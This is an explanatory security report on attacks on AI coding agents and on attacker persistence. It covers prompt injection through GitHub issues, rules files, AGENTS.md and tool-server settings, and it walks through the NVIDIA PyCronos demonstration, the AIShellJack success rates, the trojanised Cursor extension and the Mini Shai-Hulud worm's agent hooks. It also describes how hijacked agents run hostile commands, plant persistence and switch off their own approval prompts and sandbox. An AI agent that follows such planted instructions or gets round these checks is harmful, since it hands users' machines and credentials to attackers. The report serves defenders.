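# Endpoint protection and attacker persistence when AI agents run code

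## How control of an agent becomes control of a computer

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses actions, such as running a command or editing a file, and sees their results. The best-known agents that run code are made for programmers and include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot, Google's Gemini CLI and the agent inside the code editor Cursor. They can run on a laptop, a server or a machine in the vendor's cloud. Security staff use "endpoint" or "host" to mean the computer that runs the commands. An attacker who takes control of an agent can usually do anything on that computer that the agent's user can do. Often the attacker also wants to keep that ability. Persistence is any change that lets an attacker keep or regain access after a session ends, the computer restarts or a password changes.

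### What a command inherits

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a failing test. The agent program sends the request to the model, along with some of the project's files. The model replies with an action, such as a command that runs the tests. The program runs the command and sends back the output, and the model picks the next action, which might be to open a file, change a line or run the tests again. The loop continues until the model judges the task complete. NVIDIA's *From Assistant to Adversary* points out that nobody can confidently map the path of such a loop in advance, because it will probably differ each time. That also makes it hard to list in advance the commands a task should need.

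What those commands can reach depends on the user account, which is the identity a person signs in with and the operating system attaches permissions to. Every running program, or process, belongs to an account. When an agent runs a command, it starts a child process that belongs to the same account as the agent. The blog post *Your coding agent has your keys* explains that ordinary Unix file permissions do not distinguish between commands started by a person and those started by the person's agent.

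Administrator rights and control of the kernel both give more power than an ordinary account. Administrator rights allow changes that affect the whole computer, such as switching on a system service or altering protected files, and the operating system normally asks for a password or a confirmation before granting them. The kernel is the core of the operating system. It controls the hardware and decides whether each process may open a given file or connection, so code that takes over the kernel can override most other protections. An agent started from an ordinary account has neither, but it can still do a great deal of harm because the account can reach the user's source code, saved credentials and personal settings. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), a paper on restricting coding agents, lists what one unrestricted command can do: reach the network, read secrets, rewrite a project's history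 or install packages, "all with the user's privileges".

Agents do have checks on their actions. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, as of November 2026, describes a manual mode and an auto mode. In manual mode, the program asks the user before it edits files or runs anything beyond a set of read-only commands. In auto mode, now the default for interactive terminal sessions, a separate model reviews the actions in the user's place and blocks those it judges unsafe. Both checks happen before a command starts. Once a command that the user approved is running, it "can still write anywhere your user account can", unless the user has also turned on a sandbox.

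A sandbox is a set of operating-system limits on which files, network addresses and functions a program and its child processes can reach. A virtual machine (VM) goes further by simulating a computer with its own operating-system kernel, and its owner can delete and recreate the VM. Anthropic offers an optional sandbox for shell commands on the user's computer, and gives each session in its hosted cloud a separate VM.

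Companies already run anti-malware and endpoint detection and response (EDR) software on their laptops. Anti-malware blocks files or programs it recognises as malicious by their signature (a known pattern in the file), reputation or behaviour. EDR records processes, file changes and connections, raises alerts, and can block a program or cut the computer off from the network. Both monitor the whole computer and treat the agent like any other program.

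### The ways in

Indirect prompt injection is the route peculiar to AI. An attacker hides instructions in content that the agent reads, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. Older injection attacks, such as those on databases, exploit a logic flaw that a programmer can find and fix. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) traces prompt injection to the model's inability to tell the user's instructions from instructions embedded in data, which is harder to repair. A coding agent reads a lot of data from strangers, including project documentation, comments in source code, instruction files that it loads automatically from the project folder, and discussions on GitHub, the site where many programmers share their code. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) describes a developer who asks an agent to apply a fix from a public issue (a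 GitHub thread about a bug). The agent looks for a fix that a project maintainer recommends, so the researchers targeted the information about who had written what. They got Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI to run an attacker's command on the developer's machine just by posting comments.

Attackers can also get their own code installed as a skill (an add-on package of instructions, often with code, that gives an agent a new ability), a code editor extension, or one of the ready-made software packages on which most projects depend. These add-ons start with the user's permissions, so the attacker can read that user's files without needing further access. In *Plugin4Shell*, AIR, a security start-up that sells a screened marketplace for add-ons, reports that a malicious skill it made gave it control of over 26,000 agents. It also counts 925 skills, already in use on 134,000 agents, that were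 hijacked through their repositories (project folders with their change histories). These figures are good evidence that such attacks are possible, but weak evidence of how often criminals carry them out.

The last route is a flaw in the agent program itself. The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) describes eight such flaws across seven coding agents, which the firm Manifold Security disclosed in September 2026. A project's own settings for Git, the tool that tracks changes to code, can name a command, and the agents triggered that command in the background while checking which files had changed. The command ran as the user, outside the agent's sandbox and without an approval prompt. In the open-source agent goose, it ran before the program had contacted the model. The attack works only if the project arrives as a folder of files,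 for instance in a shared archive, because an ordinary Git download doesn't copy those settings.

Vendors can patch flaws of this kind, and mostly do. In 2025, Donenfeld and Vanunu found that Claude Code would run a project's hooks once the user had accepted a general question about trusting the folder (*Caught in the Hook*, 2026). Hooks are commands that start automatically at a set event, such as the opening of a session. Through a related setting, their test program opened on top of the trust question before the user could answer it. Anthropic had fixed both flaws by late September 2025. But flaws like these recur. The security company Sonar reported that a November 2025 release of Claude Code closed a similar hole at start-up, and Manifold found the same behaviour again in a June 2026 release.

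In practice, these routes overlap. Marketplaces try to keep plugins safe by pinning each one to a single reviewed version, but AIR found that four leading agents requested the pinned version without checking that they had received it. Because of this flaw in the agents, a plugin's owner could replace the reviewed code with malicious code. According to *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI had fixed the flaw by 21 September 2026, Microsoft had not, and Google did not intend to because it is retiring Gemini CLI.

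*Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) reviews 98 sources and identifies 284 distinct attacks on agents. The largest category, with 70 attacks, covers manipulation of the tools that agents call and the descriptions they use to choose them. Another 57 fall under prompt injection, 51 under skills and supply chains, and 24 under the way coding and computer-use agents execute actions. The paper cautions that these counts reflect what people have written about and don't measure how often attacks cause harm or how severe the harm is.

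### A hijacked model and a trojanised tool

Reports of "compromised agents" often conflate hijacked agents with trojanised tools. In a hijacked agent, an attacker uses something the model reads to steer it into choosing a harmful command. A trojanised tool is a program that looks genuine but contains the attacker's code, which runs regardless of what the model chooses and would run even without a model. Making a model better at spotting hostile instructions therefore helps against hijacking but not against trojanised tools.

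Two cases from October 2026 show each with little of the other. On 29 October, a tampered copy of the Claude Code extension was in Cursor's marketplace for about eleven hours, exposing up to 5,000 developers, according to the press reports and company notice that Bot Mutiny's *Cursor* (2026) summarises. OpenSourceMalware's *Trojanized Claude Code Extension Plants an SSH Backdoor* (2026) found that the package differed from the real one in a single file, where 66 lines of the attacker's code ran before Anthropic's without involving a model. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) discusses this case alongside the other, which came from the company Forever Security a week earlier. That case involved a text file in a Downloads folder with instructions for Codex to install a malicious package, which would have had no effect on a computer without an agent.

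Attackers also combine executable code with instructions to the model. Pillar Security describes a malicious editor extension that silently started the major coding agents in their most permissive mode and prompted them to find the user's keys and cloud credentials. This overlap made it difficult for Truong-Le and colleagues to count attacks. They counted two attacks through the same file as separate when one needs the model to follow instructions and the other needs only executable code.

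### NVIDIA's demonstration of 2025

At the Black Hat security conference in August 2025, NVIDIA researchers presented an attack that turns control of an agent into control of a computer. They set up a fake Python library for data analysis, PyCronos, on GitHub. They aimed to run code on the computers of the library's developers just by opening an issue or proposing a code change (a pull request), as any stranger can. Cursor was a promising target because its standing instructions to the model described issues and pull requests as useful sources of information, and users could let it run commands without asking.

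The researchers began with an issue reporting that the library's Windows support was broken, although the library had none. The issue included a command that would supposedly reproduce the error but in fact downloaded and ran the attacker's program. The researchers tested the issue on a demonstration release of Anthropic's Computer Use Agent, which works from screenshots and which Anthropic had published with a warning to run it only in isolation. When asked to help with open issues, the agent found the command on the page and ran it. Cursor recognised that the command would fetch and execute remote code, told the user about the risk and refused to run it.

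So the researchers moved the download out of the text and into a small, harmless-looking package, whose installation script fetched the attacker's program. They then opened a pull request that added this package to the library's dependencies. When a user asked Cursor to review the open pull requests, it switched to the proposed version of the code and installed the dependencies to test it. The installation script ran and opened a reverse shell, an outward connection from the victim's computer, which let the researchers run commands on the developer's own machine.

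Cursor refused a command that looked dangerous but ran one that installed dependencies, because that looked like a reviewer's normal step before testing a change. The pull request only had to get the model to install the package, whose code then ran without the model. NVIDIA's researchers concluded that designers should assume prompt injection will succeed. Their demonstration is narrower than that advice, since they owned the repository, harmed nobody, and gave no success rate. It showed that the attack was possible in mid-2025, but not how Cursor behaves now.

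A later demonstration suggests that the weakness persisted beyond that one product. In *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, a June report for 0DIN, Mozilla's bug-bounty programme for AI systems, Hall and Engelbrecht (2026) described a similar result with Claude Code. Their repository contained no malicious code. Its software stopped with an error message that named a set-up step. Claude Code ran that step as routine error recovery, and the set-up script then fetched the attacker's command from the internet. The developer saw two lines of ordinary progress messages.

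### Why the access is fragile

A reverse shell lasts only as long as its process and network connection. It ends if the process crashes or the developer restarts the laptop. The attacker may not be able to get in the same way again, because by then the developer may have rejected the pull request or removed the package, or the vendor may have patched the agent. Even if nothing has changed, the agent may not repeat its mistake, because its steps can vary from one run to the next.

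A brief connection is enough for some attackers. Someone who only wants a cloud key can copy it in seconds and use it from elsewhere until its owner cancels it. An attacker who also wants future keys, or a way from the laptop into the company's other systems, has to change something on the computer before the connection drops. Hall and Engelbrecht say their shell would let an attacker do this, and SecurityWeek, reporting on their work, also notes that a backdoor would keep access open after the shell closed.

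The code in the October extension made such changes immediately. It tried to add the attacker's key for remote login, switch on the computer's remote-login service and open a tunnel back to the attacker, with background scripts that retried about every minute. Switching on the service requires administrator rights, so on most Windows and macOS machines that step failed and the attacker could not log in. The fuller Chinese edition of the October digest, *AI 程式開發工具的擴充套件後門與惡意指引檔* (2026), adds that the key and the settings that restart the scripts stayed on the computer even if the tunnel never opened. Writing them required only an ordinary user's permissions.

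## Where attackers persist in the operating system

Operating systems start many programs automatically. A chat program opens at sign-in, a backup runs at night, and a developer's preferred settings load whenever a terminal window opens. In each case, the system reads a file or setting that names what to run. An attacker who wants to regain access later can add another entry, and the system will start the attacker's program along with the others.

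MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, publishes ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' methods. It divides them into tactics (what the attacker wants to achieve) and techniques (how the attacker does it). Persistence is one of the tactics, and many techniques appear under more than one. For instance, a scheduled task that runs with higher privileges gives the attacker those privileges as well as a way back in.

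### Programs that start by themselves

Each Windows user has a Startup folder, and Windows opens whatever is in it when that user signs in. A program running as the user can add a file there without administrator rights. A second Startup folder applies to everyone who uses the computer, and adding a file to it requires administrator rights. Entries in both folders are ordinary files, and Task Manager lists them among the startup apps.

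Scheduled tasks are more flexible, because Windows can run them at a set time, at sign-in, when the computer starts, or when a certain event appears in its logs. An ordinary user can create a task that runs on a timetable under their own account, but creating one that runs as SYSTEM, the powerful built-in account Windows uses for its own services, requires administrator rights. Windows stores each task's command, trigger and account in a file, and it logs the creation of new tasks if the company has turned on auditing for them. But Windows comes with dozens of its own tasks, so an attacker's task with an ordinary name is easy to miss.

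The Mac equivalent is a LaunchAgent, a small settings file that names a program and the conditions for running it. macOS reads these files at sign-in. One setting starts the program as soon as the file loads, and another restarts it whenever it exits, so ending the process won't keep it stopped while the file remains. Installing a LaunchAgent in the user's own Library folder doesn't require administrator rights, but installing a LaunchDaemon, which starts with the computer and runs for the whole system, does. Both leave a settings file on disk, and since 2022 macOS has also notified the user when a new background item appears and listed it in the system settings.

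Linux has two common schedulers. The older is cron, which runs commands from a timetable. Each user normally has their own timetable, and can edit it without administrator rights. A command can be set to run at a given time or whenever the computer starts, even if the user hasn't signed in. An attacker who adds a command leaves a single line in the timetable and, on most versions of Linux, a log entry each time the command runs.

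Systemd, the newer of the two, starts and supervises services on most Linux computers. A service file describes what to run, and a timer file can set when to run it. Setting up a service for the whole computer requires administrator rights, but users can also define their own services, which start when they sign in and normally stop when they sign out. The files stay on disk, and systemd records each start in its journal.

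### Files that developers change every day

The shell, the program that reads typed commands, runs a file of personal settings each time it opens. In Bash, the usual shell on Linux, this file is called .bashrc. An attacker can add a line to it without administrator rights, and that line runs the next time the user opens a terminal. It also runs when an agent program starts its commands in a shell that reads the file. Developers and installers often edit these files, so a recent change is weak evidence of an attack.

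In *Your AI, My Shell*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) put instructions in a rules file that got GitHub Copilot to download outside content and alter .bashrc. Developers use rules files to tell an agent how to write code, and often copy them from the internet. The researchers had set Copilot to run commands without asking.

A subtler method is to replace a program on the search path. When someone types "git" without its location, the shell looks through a list of folders in order and runs the first program it finds with that name. An attacker can put a different program with the same name in an earlier folder. That program runs the next time the user or the agent calls git, which may be within minutes on a developer's computer. Changing the system's own folders requires administrator rights, but programmers' machines often have a user-owned folder near the front of the list, such as the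 one used by the installer Homebrew on recent Macs. The evidence is a second program with a familiar name in an unexpected place, or a familiar program whose contents no longer match the publisher's.

Unlike the methods above, authorised keys don't rely on the computer to start anything, because the attacker gets access by connecting to it. SSH, the standard way to log in to another computer from the command line, can use a pair of keys instead of a password. The person connecting holds the private key, and the computer keeps the matching public key in a text file in the user's folder. Anyone who can write to that file can add a key and later log in as that user. There may be no suspicious process to find until the attacker connects. Changing the user's password doesn't remove this access, because the key login doesn't use the password.

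Adding an SSH key takes one line and no administrator rights, but the key is useless unless the SSH service is running and the attacker can reach it. A laptop behind a home router or company firewall usually can't be reached from the internet. Attackers therefore often combine a key with a reverse tunnel, in which the victim's computer connects out to the attacker's server and the server sends login traffic back over that connection.

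Nearly all of these places have a version that an ordinary account can change, so removing administrator rights from developers, and therefore from their agents, doesn't prevent persistence. It does stop an attacker from running code before sign-in on Windows and macOS, running it as a more powerful account, or switching on services that were off. The restriction on services mattered a great deal on 29 October 2026.

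### The extension in Cursor's marketplace

The tampered Claude Code extension used five of the places described above: an SSH key, a LaunchAgent, a scheduled task, the Startup folder and cron. According to Cursor's *Security notice*, the exposure lasted roughly eleven hours, from about 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time. Cursor's figure of 5,000 affected users is a ceiling because it counts people who requested particular versions from the marketplace and, as the company put it two weeks later, only "potentially received" the malicious build. Some of them may have done nothing themselves. *Official Claude Code Extension on Cursor Marketplace Trojanized with Persistent SSH Backdoor* (The Hacker News, 2026) quotes Jenn Gile, a co-founder of OpenSourceMalware, who said that anyone with automatic updates on could have received it.

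The first version of Cursor's notice listed only release 2.1.313. Cursor corrected it on 30 October. The corrected text, which appears in the Japanese edition, *セキュリティに関するお知らせ*, lists both 2.1.312 and 2.1.313, and only the Windows and macOS builds. A customer that had searched its computers for 2.1.313 on the first day would have had to search again for 2.1.312.

According to Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, published on 13 November, the route into the marketplace began with an access key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks, a supplier that trained and ran models for it. Fireworks exposed the key, and an attacker used it to copy stored recordings of coding-agent sessions, mostly from 2025. A few recordings still contained working credentials. The attacker used these to get into some of Cursor's business tools, found more credentials, and used one to place the tampered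 copies directly on the cache that serves the marketplace.

Anthropic didn't publish these copies. Cursor says they were never on Open VSX, the public registry that supplies its marketplace's extensions. OpenSourceMalware had reported on 30 October that its sample came from Open VSX, but acknowledged in the same post that it hadn't established where the files came from. Cursor's account is more reliable because it had access to its own systems and two more weeks to investigate.

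The attack used a trojanised editor extension and did not hijack the model. The attacker's code ran as soon as the editor loaded the extension, before the user had opened a conversation with Claude.

#### What it left on each computer

The code first added the attacker's public key to the user's list of authorized keys, with the label "svc-telemetry", which looks like a name an IT department might use. It then wrote the script that opened the tunnel and set the operating system to start that script.

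On a Mac, the code put the script and a key for the attacker's server in a hidden settings folder. A LaunchAgent named com.apple.sysmond started the script at sign-in and restarted it if it stopped. OpenSourceMalware notes that the name is a disguise, since Apple has no such LaunchAgent. On Windows, the code tried to create a scheduled task named SysMon that would start with the computer and run as SYSTEM. If it couldn't confirm that the task existed, it copied a small file into the user's Startup folder. An ordinary account can't create a SYSTEM task, so on most Windows machines the entry is more likely to be in the Startup folder. The code also had a Linux branch that used a cron entry that runs at restart, though Cursor lists no tampered Linux build.

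About a second and a half after loading, the extension also sent the attacker a description of the computer over an unencrypted connection. This included the computer's name, the username, the operating system and processor type, the home and working folders, the public internet address, and the user's Git email address. It also listed the names of up to 40 environment variables (settings that programs read when they start) whose names contained words such as KEY, TOKEN or AWS. It left out their values, so the message contained no passwords. The attacker could still use the names to work out which cloud services each person used, and could often identify their employer from the email address. With this information, the attacker could pick out the victims worth pursuing.

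The Hacker News reported that nobody had observed further malware. This is consistent with OpenSourceMalware's analysis of the code, which found that the extension had no function for downloading more programs and discarded the server's replies. To do more, the attacker needed the tunnel, which depended on the SSH service.

#### Why most of the logins could not work

The tunnel carried traffic from the attacker's server to the SSH service on the victim's computer. That service is off by default on Macs, where it is called Remote Login, and Windows desktops don't normally run it. The extension rarely had the administrator rights to turn it on.

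The code also had mistakes, which Calum Hall (2026) traced in *Official Claude Code Extension Compromise*. On macOS, the extension checked whether Remote Login was off and would switch it on only if the output contained the word "Off". When an ordinary user runs this check, macOS returns a message that the check requires administrator access. The message doesn't contain "Off", so the code carried on as if Remote Login were already running and never tried to start it. An attempt would still have failed on most Macs for lack of a password. On Windows, the code passed its set-up command to a Unix shell, which a standard Windows installation doesn't have.

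On most of these computers, the outward connection could open, but logins through it failed because Remote Login was off. The key and startup entries remained, so Cursor still told users to clean up. It warned that removing the extension might not be enough, because the startup scripts run without it. Hall notes that the backdoor was complete on Macs where the owner had already turned on Remote Login, as some developers do. On other Macs, it would have become complete if the owner turned the service on later, at least until Cursor got the hosting company to take the attacker's server offline.

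The extension never tried to turn on SSH on macOS, so a rule that looks for such an attempt in an affected Mac's process log will find nothing. The reliable traces are the startup files, the tunnel process and the added key. Hall recommends searching for the key's fingerprint as well as its label, which an attacker can change at will.

#### How it came to light

Accounts differ on who discovered the backdoor. Hall, who works for Phorion, a company that sells EDR software for Macs, writes that Phorion detected it. OpenSourceMalware credits a researcher, Dean Hardcastle, with alerting it while the attack was under way. Cursor wrote that it "identified" the incident and removed the extension immediately upon detection. These accounts may well be compatible. Phorion has a commercial interest in claiming the detection, but it did publish a detailed analysis within a day.

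### Tests with hijacked agents

The October case doesn't show whether a hijacked agent would make the same kinds of changes if the attacker controlled only text. Liu and colleagues tested this in 2025 with their AIShellJack framework. They took 314 Linux payloads, covering 70 ATT&CK techniques, from Atomic Red Team, an open library of small tests that security staff run to check whether their monitoring catches known techniques.

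For each payload, the researchers wrote a plain description of the action, removed words such as "adversary" and "steal", and put it in a project's rules file as a required first step. They then opened the project in a coding editor and asked the agent to tidy the code according to the rules. They used five public projects of 1,400 to 10,000 lines, including a TypeScript search tool, a C++ program and a Chrome extension. The agents were Cursor 1.2.2 and GitHub Copilot in Visual Studio Code 1.102, both set to run commands without asking.

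Cursor, in the mode where it picks the model itself, carried out between 66.9% and 84.1% of the attacks, depending on the project. For persistence, which means making lasting changes to the system, the average was 62.7%, with a range from 16 of 37 payloads in one project to 30 of 37 in another. Of the eleven tactics, only exfiltration (sending data out) had a lower average, at 55.6%. The rate for discovery, which covers harmless-looking actions such as listing files and settings, was 91.1%.

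The paper also breaks down results for the TypeScript project by technique. It classifies these techniques as privilege escalation, but ATT&CK also lists most of them under persistence. The figures below show successful attacks out of total attempts.

| Technique | Cursor, automatic choice of model | Cursor, Claude 4 Sonnet | Cursor, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Copilot, Claude 4 Sonnet | Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
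|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cron entries | 3/4 | 3/4 | 4/4 | 2/4 | 0/4 |
| systemd timers | 3/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 3/3 | 0/3 |
| systemd services | 3/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 3/3 | 0/3 |
| Authorised SSH keys | 1/1 | 1/1 | 1/1 | 1/1 | 0/1 |
| Scripts run at start-up or sign-in | 0/2 | 1/2 | 0/2 | 0/2 | 0/2 |

Copilot with Gemini made none of these changes, while Copilot with Claude made most of them, so the model mattered as well as the editor. Across all 314 payloads on this project, success rates ranged from 41.1% for Copilot with Gemini to 83.4% for Cursor's automatic mode. The sample for each technique is tiny, and the researchers ran each test only once, so another run could easily change a row.

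The SSH test was also milder than its label suggests. The agent had to read the list of authorised keys and write the same contents back, supposedly to check that the file was writable. Four of the five combinations did so, which shows that they would overwrite a sensitive file when instructed to by a rules file. But none of them added a stranger's key, and they might have been more likely to refuse if asked to do that.

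The scoring was also generous in counting an attack as successful if the agent ran a command that matched the intended one closely enough, even if the command didn't take full effect. In a sample checked by hand, 89.6% of the successes had fully carried out the intended action, so the headline rates slightly overstate how often the attacks achieved working persistence.

The wording of the attack also mattered. In a side test with 20 data-collection payloads, Cursor carried out 15 when the instruction had its usual wording, which called the step mandatory, and none when that claim was removed. The agents were apparently responding to the instruction's stated priority, a weakness that a vendor could perhaps train away. However, the researchers disguised the attack only with neutral wording, and a determined attacker would try many versions.

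The attack can work even if the agent needs approval to run terminal commands. In a further 314 tests on a Python project, the researchers told Cursor to write the hostile command into a source file that the developer would later run. The file contained the hostile pattern in 277 cases (88.2%). The developer then triggers the command by running the project, and the editor doesn't ask for approval because the agent itself runs no terminal command.

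All these figures describe products from mid-2025. A later article from the same project, *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (2026), reports the same 314 payloads and 41% to 84% range, so it doesn't show how newer versions behave. Cursor has since released version 3.0.0, which, according to Rapid7's *CVE-2026-48124*, fixed a flaw that let hooks in a project folder run commands each time an agent finished a turn. An attacker could use such hooks to persist without changing any of the operating system's startup lists. Microsoft warns that a single injection can last across runs if it changes the agent's instructions or scheduled actions.

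## Where attackers persist in the agent's own files

A language model carries nothing over from one session to the next, so agent programs keep text and settings on disk and load them at start-up. These include notes on how a project works, facts about the user, a list of extra tools, and commands to run first. An attacker can sometimes use an ordinary program's settings file to start another program. In an agent's files, the attacker can also write instructions in plain English, which a text editor would ignore but which can lead the agent to install a package or send an email weeks later. The agent can often edit these files itself, so an attacker who hijacks it once can get it to rewrite the instructions for its later sessions.

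### Running code or persuading the model

In June 2026, an attacker used a contributor's account to add five files to durabletask, a project in Microsoft's Azure collection on GitHub. The news site Forkast reports that four of the files each targeted a different tool. The attacker added hooks for Claude Code and Gemini CLI that run when a session starts, and a task for Microsoft's editor VS Code that runs when someone opens the folder. The attacker also wrote a rule for Cursor in ordinary language, which the editor always includes in what it sends the model. All four files led to the fifth, a program that steals credentials.

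The hooks and the task start that program without the model. They work every time if the user has trusted the folder and the tool's settings allow automatic commands. The Cursor rule works only if the model follows it, and success varied widely when Liu and colleagues tested hostile rules files.

Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, also separates text planted in an agent's memory or start-up instructions from changes to its hooks, plugins and configuration. Both can cause the same damage, but they leave different evidence and need different remedies. The main places divide like this:

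| Place | When it takes effect | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction files | When a session starts in that folder | Persuades the model |
| Saved memory | When the agent loads or looks up the note | Persuades the model |
| Hooks | At a set event, such as the start of a session | Runs code |
| Tool-server settings | When the agent starts the server, usually at launch | Runs code |
| Skills | Description at every start; instructions and scripts when the agent uses the skill | Persuades the model and can run code |
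| Scheduled agent tasks | At a set time | Starts the agent reliably, but the model may vary in what it then does |

### Instruction files

AGENTS.md is a text file where developers give an agent information about a project, such as which tools to use and how to run the tests. Codex and Cursor read it from the folder in which the user starts them. Claude Code looks for its own version, CLAUDE.md. Since September 2026, Claude Code has also read AGENTS.md when there is no CLAUDE.md, according to KIberblick's *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026), so a single planted file now reaches more agents.

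Agents treat these files as standing instructions from the user. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Secure Agent Skills* that an agent has no way to tell a line the user wrote from one that a malicious skill inserted.

The Downloads-folder case of October 2026 began with such a file. Forever Security, which sells monitoring for AI agents, stopped a customer's agent from installing function-color, a known malicious package from npm, the main registry for JavaScript code. In the company's *Markdown Is the New Executable*, Gal Weizman and Omer Samet trace the install instruction to an AGENTS.md file in the customer's Downloads folder, where the agent was running, but nobody knows how the file got there.

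Weizman and Samet showed one way it could have happened. A web page can save a file to Downloads without a click, and can choose the file's name and contents. David (2026) reports in *AGENTS.md in Downloads* that journalists at BleepingComputer tried the researchers' test page. Chrome, Edge and Firefox showed a download notification but saved the file without asking, while Brave asked first. The user then has to start an agent in that folder, perhaps to tidy it. Forever Security found that about half of its customers run a coding agent there, though that figure seems to count companies rather than individual developers.

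The planted file was a long document that looked like routine engineering guidelines, with the attack in a section near the end. That section contained instructions for Codex to add a "project tools" server, whose command installed the package, to its settings and to start a second session with the approval prompts and sandbox switched off. The attack worked in more than 90% of Forever Security's tests. Most of these tests used a harmless stand-in that opened a calculator, and the researchers ran the real package only once, in an isolated VM. According to David, the campaign behind the package delivers malware to Windows, but the planted command relied on a macOS tool, so it is unclear what the package would have done on the customer's computer.

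The model might not always follow the text, but it had to do so only once, because the settings file applies to Codex in every folder. Codex would start the attacker's server in later sessions wherever the user opened it, even if the user deleted AGENTS.md.

To test Claude Code, Forever Security wrote a CLAUDE.md file that tried to redirect the agent's traffic to a server the researchers controlled. The attack leaked a login token in about half of the tests. The researchers found Claude Code harder to fool than Codex, but the two rates can't be compared fairly because the files and goals differed.

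Weizman and Samet argue that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because agents are supposed to follow the instruction file in their folder. That seems too strong, because the attack on Codex also needed the agent to change its own settings, and a vendor could require the user's approval for that.

### Tool-server settings

A tool server is a program that gives an agent extra tools, such as a way to query a database. Many use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. To start a server on the user's computer, the agent program runs a command listed in its settings. An attacker can use an entry in these settings much like a file in the Windows Startup folder, except that the code runs when the agent starts instead of when the user signs in.

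A project can include its own tool-server settings. The AI security company Adversa tested Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor CLI and Copilot CLI, according to an article that Fixed Intel reposted. All four started a malicious project's server as soon as the user agreed to trust the folder. Each trust prompt defaulted to "Yes", so the user only had to press Enter.

Settings can also control where the agent sends its requests. Li and colleagues describe a flaw, CVE-2026-21852, in which a project's settings could point Claude Code at an attacker's server. The agent then sent its traffic, including login tokens, to that server before it notified the user. Anthropic has fixed this flaw. In its test with CLAUDE.md, Forever Security tried to get the same result by persuading the model.

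### Mini Shai-Hulud

Session-start hooks have ordinary uses, so a new hook needn't look suspicious. The security company Tenable lists setting up environments, loading credentials and checking tool versions. In spring 2026, attackers used hooks in a worm, which is malware that spreads by copying itself.

The original Shai-Hulud spread through npm in September 2025. A second wave in November reached more than 600 packages. Mini Shai-Hulud appeared on 29 April 2026 in four packages that developers use to build applications for SAP, the business software company.

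#### How it entered

Likhith (2026) gives the most detailed account of the April code in *A Mini Shai-Hulud Has Appeared*, written for StepSecurity, a company that monitors software builds. Likhith found that the attacker compromised one package with a stolen npm token, which is a credential for publishing. The attacker compromised the other three by taking over an SAP developer's GitHub account and changing the automated release process so that it revealed a publishing token. In a statement included in Snyk's *A Mini Shai-Hulud Has Appeared* (2026), SAP blamed a release process that could publish packages without anyone's approval.

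When a developer installed one of the packages, npm first ran a small script. The script downloaded a program for running JavaScript and used it to start the worm, an 11.6-megabyte file. On a laptop, the worm ran in the background while the installation finished normally. The package's genuine tools still worked, so the developer saw nothing wrong.

The worm collected npm and GitHub tokens, cloud keys, saved passwords and other secrets. It encrypted them and uploaded them to a new public repository under the victim's own GitHub account. Only the attacker had the key to decrypt them, so victims who found the repository couldn't tell which secrets the worm had taken.

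#### The hook and the folder-open task

The worm then used a stolen GitHub token to add files to every repository it could change with that token. One was a Claude Code settings file, .claude/settings.json, with a hook that ran the worm whenever a session started. The other was a VS Code file, .vscode/tasks.json, with a task that ran it whenever someone opened the folder. The worm labelled these changes as a dependency update and gave an address containing Claude's name as their author. On a project where Claude Code often makes changes, a reviewer could easily take them for routine work.

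OpenSourceMalware found that the worm wrote the VS Code task to as many as fifty branches, or parallel versions, of each repository. The attackers had copied this method from PolinRider, an earlier campaign that other researchers had found in more than 1,900 public repositories. They added the Claude Code hook themselves.

The hook and the task remain after a developer deletes the infected package and clears npm's cache, according to the security blog Hive Security. npm keeps downloaded packages in a folder called node_modules, but these files sit in the project's own folders. They are also part of the project's history on GitHub, so colleagues receive them the next time they update their copies. A colleague who had never installed the package could start the worm by opening the project, and the worm could then use that person's tokens to reach more repositories.

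As a safeguard, VS Code runs such tasks only in folders the user has trusted, and only if its settings allow automatic tasks. But developers have usually trusted the projects they work on every day, and Snyk notes that the check doesn't cover changes made after a folder is trusted. Sixteen days before the April attack, someone reported the VS Code behaviour to Microsoft, which closed the report because the editor was working as designed. A similar report about Claude Code's hook had been open for twelve days without a reply from Anthropic.

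The worm's second way to spread was to find npm tokens that could publish without a further login check and use them to add itself to other packages. The code for this was complete, but Snyk had seen no infected packages beyond the original four when it published its analysis on 29 April.

#### The waves of 11 and 19 May

The wave of 11 May began with TanStack, a popular family of libraries for building web applications. The attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in six minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). The attacker first got TanStack's automated builds on GitHub to process an outsider's proposed change, then planted files in a shared cache and read a publishing token from the build machine's memory. The packages carried valid certificates of origin because TanStack's own release system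 published them.

The worm spread from TanStack to packages from other publishers, including the AI company Mistral. Borecraft (2026), drawing on the security companies Aikido and Snyk, reported at least 169 packages and 373 malicious versions on 12 May. *Mini Shai Hulud* (Walton, 2026) puts the total at more than 170 packages across npm and PyPI, the Python registry. These totals are higher than the figure of 42, which covers only TanStack, because they include the whole wave. They also vary by tracker and date.

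On 19 May, the attacker used an npm account called atool, which controlled the @antv charting packages. Carlsen-Phelan's *Mini Shai-Hulud targets AI coding agents* gives a total of about 323 packages, while the security company Armor counts 317 in 22 minutes. The totals may differ because Armor counts only @antv packages, and the account also controlled others.

Likhith found the Claude Code and VS Code hooks in the SAP packages on 29 April, and Walton reported them again on 12 May. This contradicts Carlsen-Phelan's claim that the 19 May wave introduced them. Snyk cites an even earlier attack on agent configuration, in March 2026, in which attackers used stolen tokens to publish a malicious VS Code extension aimed at five coding agents.

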